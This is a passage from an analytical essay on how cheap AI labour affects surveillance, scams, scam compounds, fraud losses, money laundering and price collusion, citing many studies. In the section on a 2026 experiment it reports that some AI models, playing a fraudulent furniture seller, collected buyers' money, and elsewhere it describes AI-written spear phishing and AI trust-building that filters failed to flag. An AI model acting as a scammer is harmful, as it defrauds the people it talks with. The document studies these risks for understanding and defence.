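Employers can get data more easily than governments can, because staff write their messages on the company's own systems. On the assumptions above, a company with 1,000 employees would need 14 full-time analysts, costing $1.8 million a year, to read everything they send and receive. A language model would do it for about $6,000. Few companies would pay $1.8 million to find out what their staff are saying, but many could afford $6,000.

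Amazon's warehouse system measured how fast people worked. With a system that reads messages, a manager could also find out who is unhappy, who is looking for another job and who is talking about a union. The same system could find bullying that nobody has reported, or a trader hiding losses. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not stop an employer from using AI to search messages for facts.

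### The case for cheaper surveillance

Police use surveillance to solve crimes, and cheaper methods let them investigate cases that would never have justified a five-car team. An officer who doesn't have to sit in a car for four weeks can interview witnesses or visit victims instead. Most people would welcome this when the target is a violent gang and a judge has approved the tracking.

The evidence that cameras reduce crime is fairly good. In a 2019 review of forty years of research, Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with closed-circuit television compared with similar areas without it. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no clear reduction in violent crime. Crime fell more where staff actively watched the screens than where the cameras only recorded. If AI can watch about as well as staff do, many existing cameras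 could become more useful.

Child protection already depends on automatic detection. Online platforms compare uploaded images with databases of known abuse material, which no team of people could do at that scale. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects these reports in the United States, received more than 36 million reports of suspected abuse in 2023. Such reports have led police to offenders and to children in danger. But the number of reports is a poor measure of the benefit, because many concern copies of the same images and police cannot investigate them all.

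Fraud detection is another large use. Banks automatically check card payments for signs of fraud, and customers seldom object because the bank has the data anyway and the aim is to protect their money. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. That is the Treasury's own figure, and it doesn't show what staff would have recovered without the software.

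Some defenders of automated review add that it can be less intrusive than human review, because an analyst might gossip about innocent messages, whereas software can scan and delete them without embarrassing anyone. This argument is reasonable if the agency does delete the messages, but if it keeps them, anyone who later gains access can search them for a different purpose.

The benefits of surveillance are easiest to defend when it targets a specific, serious harm and someone outside the agency can check what the agency does. In those cases, making surveillance cheaper is mostly a gain. But if a government uses the same tools to identify protesters, they do more harm the better they work.

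### What still limits surveillance

Even if AI can read messages without staff, an agency still has to obtain them. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which prevents the service itself from seeing what its users write. To read those messages, an agency has to get into one of the phones or persuade someone in the conversation to hand them over. Both are hard to do to millions of people at once.

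Agencies can get round part of this limit by buying data. Location records and browsing histories show where a person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, though they do not contain messages. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, calls on Congress to make federal law enforcement agencies disclose what data they buy and how they use it. Cheaper analysis makes such records more valuable, just as cheaper calls made a larger licence more valuable to the telesales firm. Agencies therefore have a stronger reason to buy the records or lobby for access to them.

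Errors limit surveillance too, especially when its target is rare. Suppose a city of one million people contains 100 who are planning serious violence. A model reads everyone's messages, catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 10,089 people in total, 9,999 of them innocent. If an officer needs ten hours to check each person, the checks require 39 full-time officers and cost about $5 million a year, nearly as much as the $6 million spent on reading the messages.

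Thirty-nine officers is still far fewer than the 14,000 analysts needed to read the messages by hand. If a better model wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of innocent people, about four officers could do the checking. The errors therefore do more to harm the people on the list than to make the system unaffordable. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020 after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a facial-recognition match alone.

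Police who have to convince a court need those ten hours of checking, but a regime that only wants to frighten its opponents can skip them and may not mind questioning some innocent people.

Courts can restore some of the protection that the high cost of surveillance used to give. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone location records, even though the phone company holds them. The decision did not settle how the Fourth Amendment applies to AI that analyses video from public places. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that using this AI in police real-time crime centres, which combine feeds from many cameras, counts as a search under the reasoning of *Jones* and *Carpenter*, in contrast to the older view that people have no privacy in public. A warrant requirement would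 make the police justify each search to a judge, which takes time however cheap the technology becomes.

Acting on what the software finds also takes staff to question suspects, make arrests and run prisons, and a ruler still depends on those people to obey orders. Following 10,089 people for 28 days, with five cars for each person, would cost almost $1.9 billion, so an agency with that many people to follow would have to choose among them or use cheaper methods such as GPS.

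This limits arrests more than it limits the effect on everyone else. People who believe the police can identify every face in a crowd may stay at home, leaving the police with nobody to arrest. Beraja and colleagues list deterrence among the ways facial recognition may reduce unrest, along with identifying new faces at a protest and tracking people the police already suspect.

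## Which frauds were held back by the cost of labour?

AI makes it cheap to read and write messages, which changes little for bulk spam but a great deal for frauds that rely on conversation. Someone who sends a billion near-identical emails already spends almost nothing on each recipient, while someone who befriends victims over several weeks has to pay or force people to write the messages.

### Bulk spam

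In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how many people respond to spam. They infiltrated part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites. In a campaign for an online pharmacy, Storm tried to send almost 350 million of the altered emails over 26 days, and 28 people tried to buy something. That is about one sale for every 12 million emails, and the sales would have brought in $2,732.

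Advertisers who send letters get a response to about 2 per cent of them and pay at least 25 cents for each letter. At Storm's response rate, they would spend about $3 million on postage for each sale. Even hiring someone else to send the spam would have lost money, because the going rate was a little under $80 per million emails, or about $1,000 per sale, and the average purchase was just under $100.

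Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. If so, their main cost was the labour of maintaining the software, which perhaps took two or three good programmers. The study covered only about 1.5 per cent of the network. If the rest did equally well, the campaign brought in about $7,000 a day.

At that scale, labour hardly affects how much spam gets sent. The whole network would have sent close to a billion pharmacy emails a day, so three programmers earning $100,000 a year each would add about $1 to the cost of a million emails. AI could replace the programmers, but the owners already had good reason to send as many emails as they could. Blocking was a more serious obstacle, since 81 per cent of the machines that reported deliveries appeared on a single widely used blacklist. AI could make the emails more convincing, but even ten times as many sales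 would mean only one sale for every 1.2 million emails.

### Why an obvious scam can be profitable

Other frauds begin with an email that takes little work to send, but they require much more labour as soon as somebody replies. The best-known example is the email from a stranger offering a share of a fortune stuck in Nigeria. Of the emails of this kind catalogued on one website, 51 per cent named Nigeria and another 34 per cent named other West African countries, even though many people now associate Nigeria with scams. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that the suspicious story saves the scammer labour.

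Everyone who replies takes up the scammer's time, and most people who answered a believable email would back out before paying. An absurd story puts these people off at the start, so the few who do reply are unusually likely to send money. A more plausible email would attract more replies and more victims, but the scammer would waste so much time on people who never paid that profit would fall.

Let d be the fraction of people who would pay, G the net gain from each of them and C the cost of a conversation that leads nowhere. Talking to everyone is profitable only if

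d > C / (G + C)

If 1 per cent of people would pay, a scammer choosing people at random makes a profit only if the gain from a victim is more than 99 times the cost of a failed conversation. Herley suggests that perhaps one person in 10,000, or fewer, would pay in the Nigerian scam, so the scammer has to be very selective.

How selective a scammer needs to be depends on the cost of each conversation. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer ranks people by how promising they look, and nine times out of ten ranks someone who would pay above someone who would not. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million people would each pay $1,000, and that a conversation costs $100. The first row of the table scales Herley's figures to that population, and the other two rows apply the same model to cheaper conversations.

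| Cost of a conversation | People the scammer talks to | People who pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 16,000 | 3,400 |
| $10 | 188,000 | 8,200 |
| $1 | 648,000 | 9,900 |

When talking to each target costs a scammer $100, the most profitable strategy misses two-thirds of the people who would have paid, because finding them would mean talking to too many who wouldn't. At $1 per target, it misses almost none of them. This drop in cost nearly triples the number of victims and increases the number of people who have to deal with a scammer fortyfold.

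The table understates the growth in victims because it assumes that everyone who pays has $1,000 to lose. When a conversation costs $100, a scammer would lose money on a person who has only $80, however trusting that person is. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, uses similar reasoning to explain why most people, even those who take few precautions, never experience attacks that require effort for each victim.

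Cheaper conversations also make fraud less risky for the scammer. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 finds a victim. At $20 per conversation, a scammer with $10,000 can afford 500 conversations and has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before finding any victims. At 20 cents each, the same budget buys 50,000 conversations, and the scammer can expect about 50 victims. Small operators who could not have survived a run of bad luck can now enter the business.

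Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that scams were limited by the labour of persuading people to send money, rather than by the number of people who answered the first email. If they and Herley are right, opening messages should become more believable as AI reduces the labour of conversation, because scammers will no longer need to put off sceptics. People who have learned to look for absurd stories would then find scams harder to recognise.

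Scammers may still have one reason to be choosy, because banks and researchers can use AI to pose as victims. Herley suggested in 2012 that fake victims could make fraud unprofitable by wasting scammers' time, but that works less well when the time costs almost nothing. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models decoys that do more damage by reporting the accounts scammers have to reveal to receive money.

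Far fewer decoys are needed if each one also costs the scammer an account. Suppose a conversation costs 20 cents and a real person brings in $2 on average. If decoys only waste time, they have to make up 90 per cent of the scammer's conversations to eliminate the profit. If each decoy also costs the scammer an account worth $200, less than 1 per cent is enough. This assumes that every decoy gets as far as the payment request, but scammers will try to spot them sooner. In their simulations, Satyam and colleagues find that scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys are common enough, and that defenders gain more than scammers when both improve at the same pace. Those results depend on the numbers they chose for the model.

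### Emails written for one person

A tailored phishing email takes more work than bulk spam but less than a long conversation. It uses facts about the recipient to get them to click on a harmful link. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested such emails on 101 people, mostly from universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing. They randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25.

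| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a person checking | 56% |

One person more or fewer changes these rates by about 4 percentage points, so the last three are effectively equal. Researching one person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI did both for about 4 cents.

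Heiding and colleagues then estimated how many emails an offender would need to send to recover the cost of building the AI system. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and, in their middle case, that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to one. Each AI email then earns $1.72 on average, or $1.58 after about 14 cents for computing, sending and a minute of somebody's time. Building the system would cost about $16,120 in programmers' time, so the offender would break even after about 10,200 emails. That number falls to about 2,900 if more clicks lead to a successful fraud and rises to about 54,000 if fewer do. An email that took half an hour to write by hand would lose about $1 at average Russian wages, so on these assumptions AI can make tailored phishing profitable.

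The estimate has two weaknesses. It leaves out the work of turning a click into money, which the researchers acknowledge probably makes their profit estimate too high, and it takes the 2.35 per cent from legitimate online marketing. The AI's advantage over human experts is also smaller than it looks, because the experts wrote a single email that suited all 25 people in their group. Half an hour of work spread over 25 recipients costs about 11 cents each, roughly the same as the AI. The AI has a clear advantage only when the targets are so varied that each needs a separate email.

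AI can also help defenders. One of the models tested flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to show how often it would block real mail. If a filter that good were in general use, it would cut the average return on an AI phishing email from $1.72 to about 5 cents, less than the email costs.

By late 2026, AI could hold a whole conversation for less than that 2024 email had cost. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models play an online seller who offers free furniture, collects a delivery fee of up to $70 and never delivers. The same model also played the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61 per cent. Running both sides of all the conversations cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment.

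The buyers were software instructed to want the furniture, so the 61 per cent figure is little guide to how often real people would pay. The differences between the buyers are more informative. When the seller cooperated, most buyers paid in about nine out of ten conversations, but those who wanted to know the seller's identity paid in only 21 per cent.

The sellers differed even more. Grok 4.7 refused every time, Claude Opus 5.5 took the money in 25 of its 120 conversations, and Kimi K3 took it in 99. An offender needs only one model that complies, so refusals by the others protect people only to the extent that the compliant models are less capable or more expensive.

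### Inside a scam compound

Romance-baiting takes weeks of conversation, and criminal groups in South-East Asia have built compounds to supply the labour. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom had been trafficked, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. The researchers also spoke to five victims.

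Workers first contact large numbers of strangers, then spend weeks or months gaining the trust of the most promising, and finally pass them to senior staff, who persuade them to invest. As Herley's model would predict, the workers quickly drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff worked on the first two stages, contact and trust-building. The other 13 per cent took the victims' money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else. If AI took over all the contact and trust-building, about 39 people could handle as many victims as 300 do now. If the division kept all 300 and moved everyone into the remaining jobs, it could handle at most about 7.7 times as many victims (100 / 13).

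That is an upper limit, and the real figure is probably far lower. Insiders said that the last stage always goes to the most skilled staff, because one mistake can waste weeks of preparation, so a typist can't simply move into it. The division would also need 7.7 times as many victims and ways to receive their money. If AI did only two-thirds of the conversation work, the same number of staff could handle about 2.4 times as many victims.

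The captive workers who write the messages make up 87 per cent of the staff, but only 63 per cent of the labour bill if a skilled fraudster costs four times as much as one of them. Spending on buildings and bribes makes replaceable labour an even smaller share of total costs, but that share is probably still many times higher than on a pig farm.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that ran without people. They said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI.

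This is plausible, because captives earn little or nothing and each can handle dozens of conversations at once. If keeping a worker costs $600 a month and they handle 30 conversations, each conversation costs $20 a month. Forced labour let fraudsters get around the limit that wages impose before AI did, and it has delayed the switch to AI, much as cheap hand picking delayed the mechanical cotton picker in the Southeast. The insiders were describing prices in 2024 and 2025, and AI has become cheaper since.

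### Can AI win a stranger's trust?

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could build trust. For a week, 22 participants texted each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. They believed both were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. 46 per cent did so for the AI and 18 per cent for the human. Participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy, with one calling it "a very good listener", and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

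These percentages represent about ten and four people. On a standard test for paired results, a gap that small is statistically significant only if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The evidence on trust is stronger, since a gap as large as the one in overall trust scores would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Another ten people enrolled but dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest.

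The human and the AI also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity app respectively, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings, so we can't infer from the 46 per cent how many people would lose money.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. A scammer with months of practice, working under threat of violence, might do better. Participants had also agreed to chat every day, whereas many real targets stop replying after the first few messages. Other features of the study may have made the AI look weaker than it would be in a real scam. The AI had only a week, most participants had degrees and were probably more used to technology than the average victim, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

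The study supports the modest conclusion that by 2025 AI could do the trust-building at least as well as a briefly trained person. That may be enough for a criminal group if AI costs less per conversation.

AI suppliers will find this use hard to detect. The researchers ran three commercial content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, and none of the filters identified any as a scam. One of them had caught 98 per cent of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands. The early weeks of romance-baiting consist of friendly conversation, which is harmless by itself.

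### What happens to the forced workers?

*AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025) cites a United Nations estimate that criminals hold hundreds of thousands of people from more than 50 countries in the region's scam centres. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Wired, 2026) describes a texting study whose researchers argue that chatbots could soon take over much of these people's work. Scam centres that no longer needed people to type messages would have less reason to traffic them, which would be a large gain even if the fraud continued.

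So far, however, AI in the compounds resembles better cotton seed more than the mechanical cotton picker, because it makes each captive more productive without replacing them. With a good translation system, a worker can write to victims in languages the worker doesn't speak, so a compound can use more of the people it traffics and reach more countries. Some compounds have also tried using AI to let one worker handle more conversations. Demand for captives could therefore rise, as demand for people to pick cotton did when seed improved.

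Even if AI replaces most of the typing, the number of typists depends on how much the business grows. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the conversation work in the Myanmar division, and the number of people who lose their savings to it triples. The division would then need about 157 typists instead of 261, and trafficking for this work would fall by 40 per cent. If the number of victims grew more than fivefold, the division would need more typists than before.

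Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, doubts that trafficking will fall much, because the groups that run it can use the same networks for other purposes. She says in Ang's article that AI "will simply reshape what we are seeing".

Automation could also weaken efforts to close the compounds. Foreign governments have often pressed Thailand, Cambodia and Myanmar to act after a crime against one of their citizens, such as the kidnapping of the Chinese actor Wang Xing in Thailand in January 2025. International pressure has led to thousands of arrests in Cambodia and Myanmar. Ling Li, who worked on the study with Gressel, fears that governments will lose interest when fewer of their citizens are at risk of trafficking, even if more of them are losing money to fraud.

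Li also expects police to have more trouble finding informants as software replaces the workers. Much of what researchers know about the compounds comes from people who escaped or were released, including most of the 115 low-level workers in the study.

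## Has AI raised fraud losses, and what still limits them?

Fraud losses in the United States are rising quickly, but the available figures can't show how much of the rise is due to AI. Reported losses grew faster in the two years before ChatGPT became popular than they have since. Fraudsters clearly use AI to write to people, but there is much less evidence that they use it to collect and hide the money.

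### What the loss figures count

Most official fraud statistics are based on complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, gathers reports from the public and nearly 180 other sources. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) puts reported losses at $15.9 billion for 2025, up 27 per cent from $12.5 billion in 2024. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers internet crime and includes business losses, puts them at $20.9 billion, up 26 per cent. Adding the two would count some losses twice, because the FBI shares complaints with the FTC.

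Surveys also reach victims who never complained to the government. In Gallup's survey of 5,173 American adults, *United States of Scams* (2026), 6 per cent said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025. Gallup estimates a national total of $68 billion from their losses. Only 13 per cent of the scams in the survey had been reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025), an earlier survey analysis, estimates unreimbursed losses of at least $42.7 billion in 2024.

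The largest estimates are scaled up from complaints. The Consumer Federation of America's figure, reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), is about seven times the FBI's.

| Source and year | Losses | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2025 | $15.9 billion | Fraud that consumers reported |
| FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Internet crime that people and businesses reported |
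| Aspen Institute, 2024 | At least $42.7 billion | Survey estimate, after refunds |
| Gallup, 2025 | $68 billion | Survey estimate of each victim's costliest scam, before refunds |
| Consumer Federation of America, 2025 | $148.2 billion | FBI losses, scaled up for unreported crime |
| FTC, 2024 | Up to $195.9 billion | FTC losses, scaled up for unreported fraud |

Gallup's total is based on about 310 victims, so each represents roughly 49,000 adults. Without an adjustment for extreme answers, one victim who lost $50,000 would add about $2.4 billion to the total. But 56 per cent of the scams cost $500 or less (Ash, 2026, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*).

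### Losses were already rising

The FBI's series goes back far enough to compare growth before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

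In dollars, however, the last two increases were the largest, at more than $4 billion each. Growth might also have slowed more without AI, and no data series can rule that out.

Changes in reporting could explain some of the rise. If the share of losses that victims report went from 13 to 15 per cent, reported losses would grow by 15 per cent with no additional fraud. But reporting is unlikely to explain all of it. In 2024 the number of reports to the FTC was stable while losses rose by 25 per cent, because a larger share of the people who reported a fraud had lost money. In 2025 the number of reports rose by about 15 per cent and the average loss per report by about 10 per cent. The FTC attributes the long-run increase largely to people who lost $100,000 or more. Inflation was about 3 per cent in 2025, so it explains very little of the rise.

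Cryptocurrency features in 54 per cent of the losses reported to the FBI, which helps explain why the total is so high. But it doesn't explain why 2025 was worse than 2024, because losses involving cryptocurrency grew by 22 per cent that year, while all other losses grew by about 31 per cent.

Britain and Australia have not followed the American trend. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, recorded fraud losses of £1.3 billion in 2021 and £1.17 billion in 2024, followed by a 3 per cent rise in the first half of 2025. In Australia, reported scam losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024. These series count different things, so only their trends can be compared. Fraudsters could use the same AI models against people in all three countries, so differences in banking, regulation and enforcement must matter a good deal.

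### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, which made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of losses. The Consumer Federation of America's figure of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud equals the FBI's loss figure multiplied by seven, so it seems to add no separate evidence about AI.

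Victims often can't tell whether they were writing to a person or a machine. Only 2.7 per cent of romance fraud complaints to the FBI mention AI, yet all 34 of the recent scam-compound insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said they used it daily. In Gallup's survey, victims reported AI or a deepfake (a synthetic image, video or voice of a real person) in 12 per cent of scams, but that figure also depends on what they noticed. Victims might also mention AI when the fraudster never used it, for example if they bought into a fake "AI trading" scheme.

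Total losses reported to the FBI rose by $4.3 billion in 2025. If none of the $893 million in complaints labelled as involving AI would have been lost without it, those complaints would account for about a fifth of the increase. The true share could be higher, because victims missed some uses of AI, or much lower, because many of these frauds would have happened anyway.

There is also little evidence that AI increases the loss from each fraud. The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. But most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. Among investment scams, the average loss was $145,000 for complaints that mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. Among romance scams, the average was lower for complaints that mentioned AI, at $30,400 compared with $40,100.

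Government impersonation looks more like a fraud that AI might have expanded. Losses rose by 97 per cent in 2025 and complaints by 87 per cent. Call centres run many of these frauds, and keeping a frightened person on the phone takes a lot of labour. But complaints mentioning AI account for only $7 million of the $798 million lost.

### What fraudsters discuss with each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how criminals discuss and use AI, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages covering over fifteen years. They found early use of AI in bulk schemes that earn little per attempt, such as running fake social media accounts and manipulating search results, and in some romance scams.

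Hughes and colleagues found that AI had done little to disrupt skilled crime. Beginners had little use for AI coding tools because they could already get ready-made scripts. Skilled criminals used AI mainly to check for errors and to replace the reference sheets and borrowed code they used before. Programming is also a fairly small part of the business. They argue that growth depends more on automating dull work such as administration, customer management and cashing out, which police and banks try to make harder.

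Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied where in the fraud process people talk about AI. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, an English-language dark-web forum. They sorted the communities by stage of fraud and searched for the names of AI models and tools.

| Stage | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
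|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out bank fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the proceeds | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The last two stages account for only eight of the 1,102 mentions, partly because they are the smallest communities. If their members had mentioned AI as often as people in the three middle stages, there would still have been only about 25. AI also appeared late, reaching bank fraud discussions 18 months after ChatGPT's release and laundering discussions 27 months after it.

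Forum posts are an imperfect measure of AI use because people discuss tools that are new or troublesome and seldom mention the ones they use every day. The search terms also omitted Chinese models such as DeepSeek and would have missed a post that just said "AI". Sundriyal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the low numbers reflect a lasting limit, a delay or the way people talk in semi-public places. Their data end in January 2026, and AI models have improved considerably since.

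Organised scam compounds would probably be almost invisible on such a forum, because they train workers in-house and have no need to ask strangers for advice in English. Hughes and colleagues explicitly exclude serious organised crime groups from their study. Yet the FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, the largest source of losses at $7.2 billion, largely to organised groups in South-East Asia. The forum studies are good evidence that AI had not turned large numbers of novices into capable criminals by early 2026, but they provide much less evidence about the groups that take the most money.

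AI may also push skilled people into these businesses by eliminating their legal jobs. Hughes and colleagues observe that the legal technology industry often draws talent away from cybercrime. Layoffs would weaken that pull, and laid-off programmers would be the skilled users who get the most from AI tools. Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022), in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, found that workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became 23 per cent more likely to commit a crime. But their study covers all kinds of crime, and most of the workers were not programmers, so they had less to lose from a conviction than a well-paid engineer with savings.

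### Why stolen money is hard to move

Florêncio and Herley (2012), in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?*, argue that the hard part for a fraudster with a stolen password is getting the money out. US banks must generally refund customers for unauthorized transfers. The bank can then trace the transfer and try to reverse it, so a thief who sends the money to their own account can be identified and may lose it.

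The thief therefore needs a money mule, someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible method. When the victim notices the theft, the bank reverses the first payment, and the mule bears the loss. Few people will do this more than once, and the mule's account quickly becomes useless.

Stolen passwords, by contrast, outnumbered available mules by as much as 10,000 to one, according to a Cisco estimate cited by Florêncio and Herley. Suppose a gang has passwords to 10,000 accounts and enough mules to empty 50 of them. Another 10,000 passwords would earn it nothing, but another mule would let it empty one more account. If AI made stealing passwords free, most of the gain would go to whoever could supply mules, because gangs would bid up the commission.

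In one case described by the FBI, for example, an elderly homebuyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million in March 2025 to an account named in a fraudulent email. The FBI had the account frozen and learned that its owner was also a victim, whom fraudsters had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the payment. It isn't known why the fraudsters used a frozen account again.

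### Do cryptocurrency and AI remove the limit?

Florêncio and Herley's argument applies to payments the victim never approved. In a romance-baiting scam, the victim makes the payment willingly, and no bank can reverse it if it is in cryptocurrency, so the scammer no longer needs a mule. AI and cryptocurrency therefore complement each other, since AI helps scammers win the victim's consent and cryptocurrency makes the payment hard to undo.

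The FBI's figures fit this explanation. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payment. AI can write such emails well, but the money nearly always moves through banks, and only 3 per cent of the losses involve cryptocurrency. Reported losses to this kind of fraud rose by 3 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, losses to investment fraud rose by 89 per cent, and in 2025 cryptocurrency was involved in 84 per cent of them. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies may have improved their checks, and a sharp rise in the price of bitcoin made fake investments easier to sell.

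Cryptocurrency only delays the problem, because criminals who want to pay staff or buy property still have to turn much of their cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Transactions leave a public record, and exchanges can freeze accounts. Some fraudsters avoid both banks and cryptocurrency by sending couriers to collect gold from victims' homes. The FBI received about 725 complaints about such scams in 2025, with losses of $312 million, an average of about $430,000 per complaint. Fraudsters presumably risk a courier's arrest because they have trouble moving money in easier ways.

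AI may help to recruit mules, though it can't collect gold, because deceiving people is mostly conversation. The account owner in the Missouri case had been deceived, and fake job offers can draw in others who don't realise they are laundering money. AI can also produce forged documents for opening accounts, although only 0.18 per cent of the posts and comments about forged identities on Dread mentioned AI. Easier recruitment would loosen the limit without removing it, because banks can close the new accounts as they find them.

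### What defenders have gained

According to UK Finance, British banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, about 67p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. That figure covers all the banks' security measures, so it doesn't isolate AI's contribution.

Project Hertha, a 2025 experiment by the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England, tested whether AI that sees payments across a whole payment system can find criminal accounts that individual banks miss. On simulated data for 1.8 million accounts, the additional analysis helped banks find 12 per cent more illicit accounts. For new patterns of crime, the improvement was 26 per cent. These gains are useful because they come at the stage where fraudsters are most constrained, but real criminals would adapt in ways that the simulated ones did not.

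Email providers report improvements of a similar size. In 2023 Google said that a new way of processing text had raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38 per cent and cut false alarms by 19 per cent. A year later it said that a language model trained on spam and phishing was blocking 20 per cent more spam. Neither figure measures how much money this saved users.

Airtel, a telecoms company in India, began using AI to warn customers about suspected spam calls in September 2024. Citing government data, it said the value of cybercrime losses on its network had fallen by 69 per cent by June 2025. Complaints fell by only 14 per cent. A few very large frauds can dominate the value of losses in a given month, so the fall in complaints is probably the better guide. It is also unclear how much of either fall was due to the warnings, because there is no comparison with other networks.

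Once the money has been sent, stopping the loss depends more on speed than on prediction. The FBI tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers in 2025 and froze 58 per cent of it. But that $1.16 billion was less than 6 per cent of all the losses reported to it. Most victims report the fraud too late or have paid in ways that are hard to reverse.

Victims who trust the fraudster may not complain. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent did not know they were being deceived. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. Software can help find such people, but someone still has to convince them that the investment, and often the friend who recommended it, is fake.

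## What grows when coordinating people and filing claims become cheap?

Some harmful practices take little work but a lot of cooperation. A petrol station owner can raise a price in a minute, but usually gains nothing unless the station across the road raises its price too. Coordination cost is the expense and risk of getting people to agree on a plan, keep it secret or follow it.

Coordinating a plan gets much harder as the number of people rises. Suppose a plan fails if anyone refuses, and each person independently has a 90 per cent chance of going along with it. The plan has a 73 per cent chance of working with three people and a 12 per cent chance with twenty. AI can make such plans easier by replacing some of the people, or by letting the rest act together without speaking to each other.

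### Price collusion

A cartel is a group of competitors that work together to keep prices high. Its members have to settle on a price, notice when one of them secretly undercuts it, and punish the cheat, usually with a price war. They used to do this through meetings and phone calls, which left evidence for investigators to find.

Pricing software can coordinate prices among competitors without a meeting. A program that experiments with prices can learn that a high price lasts as long as rivals match it. It can check rivals' prices all day and respond to a cut within minutes. If competitors all buy the same software, its supplier can also coordinate them, using data they would never have shared with each other.

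Speed matters because a firm that undercuts a coordinated price profits only until its rivals respond. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price and $600 a day when they compete. If one undercuts the other, it earns $1,600 a day until the other responds. If the response takes a week, the first station gains $4,200, more than the $4,000 it would lose in a ten-day price war. If software responds within an hour, the station gains at most $25, and even a one-day price war would lose it $400.

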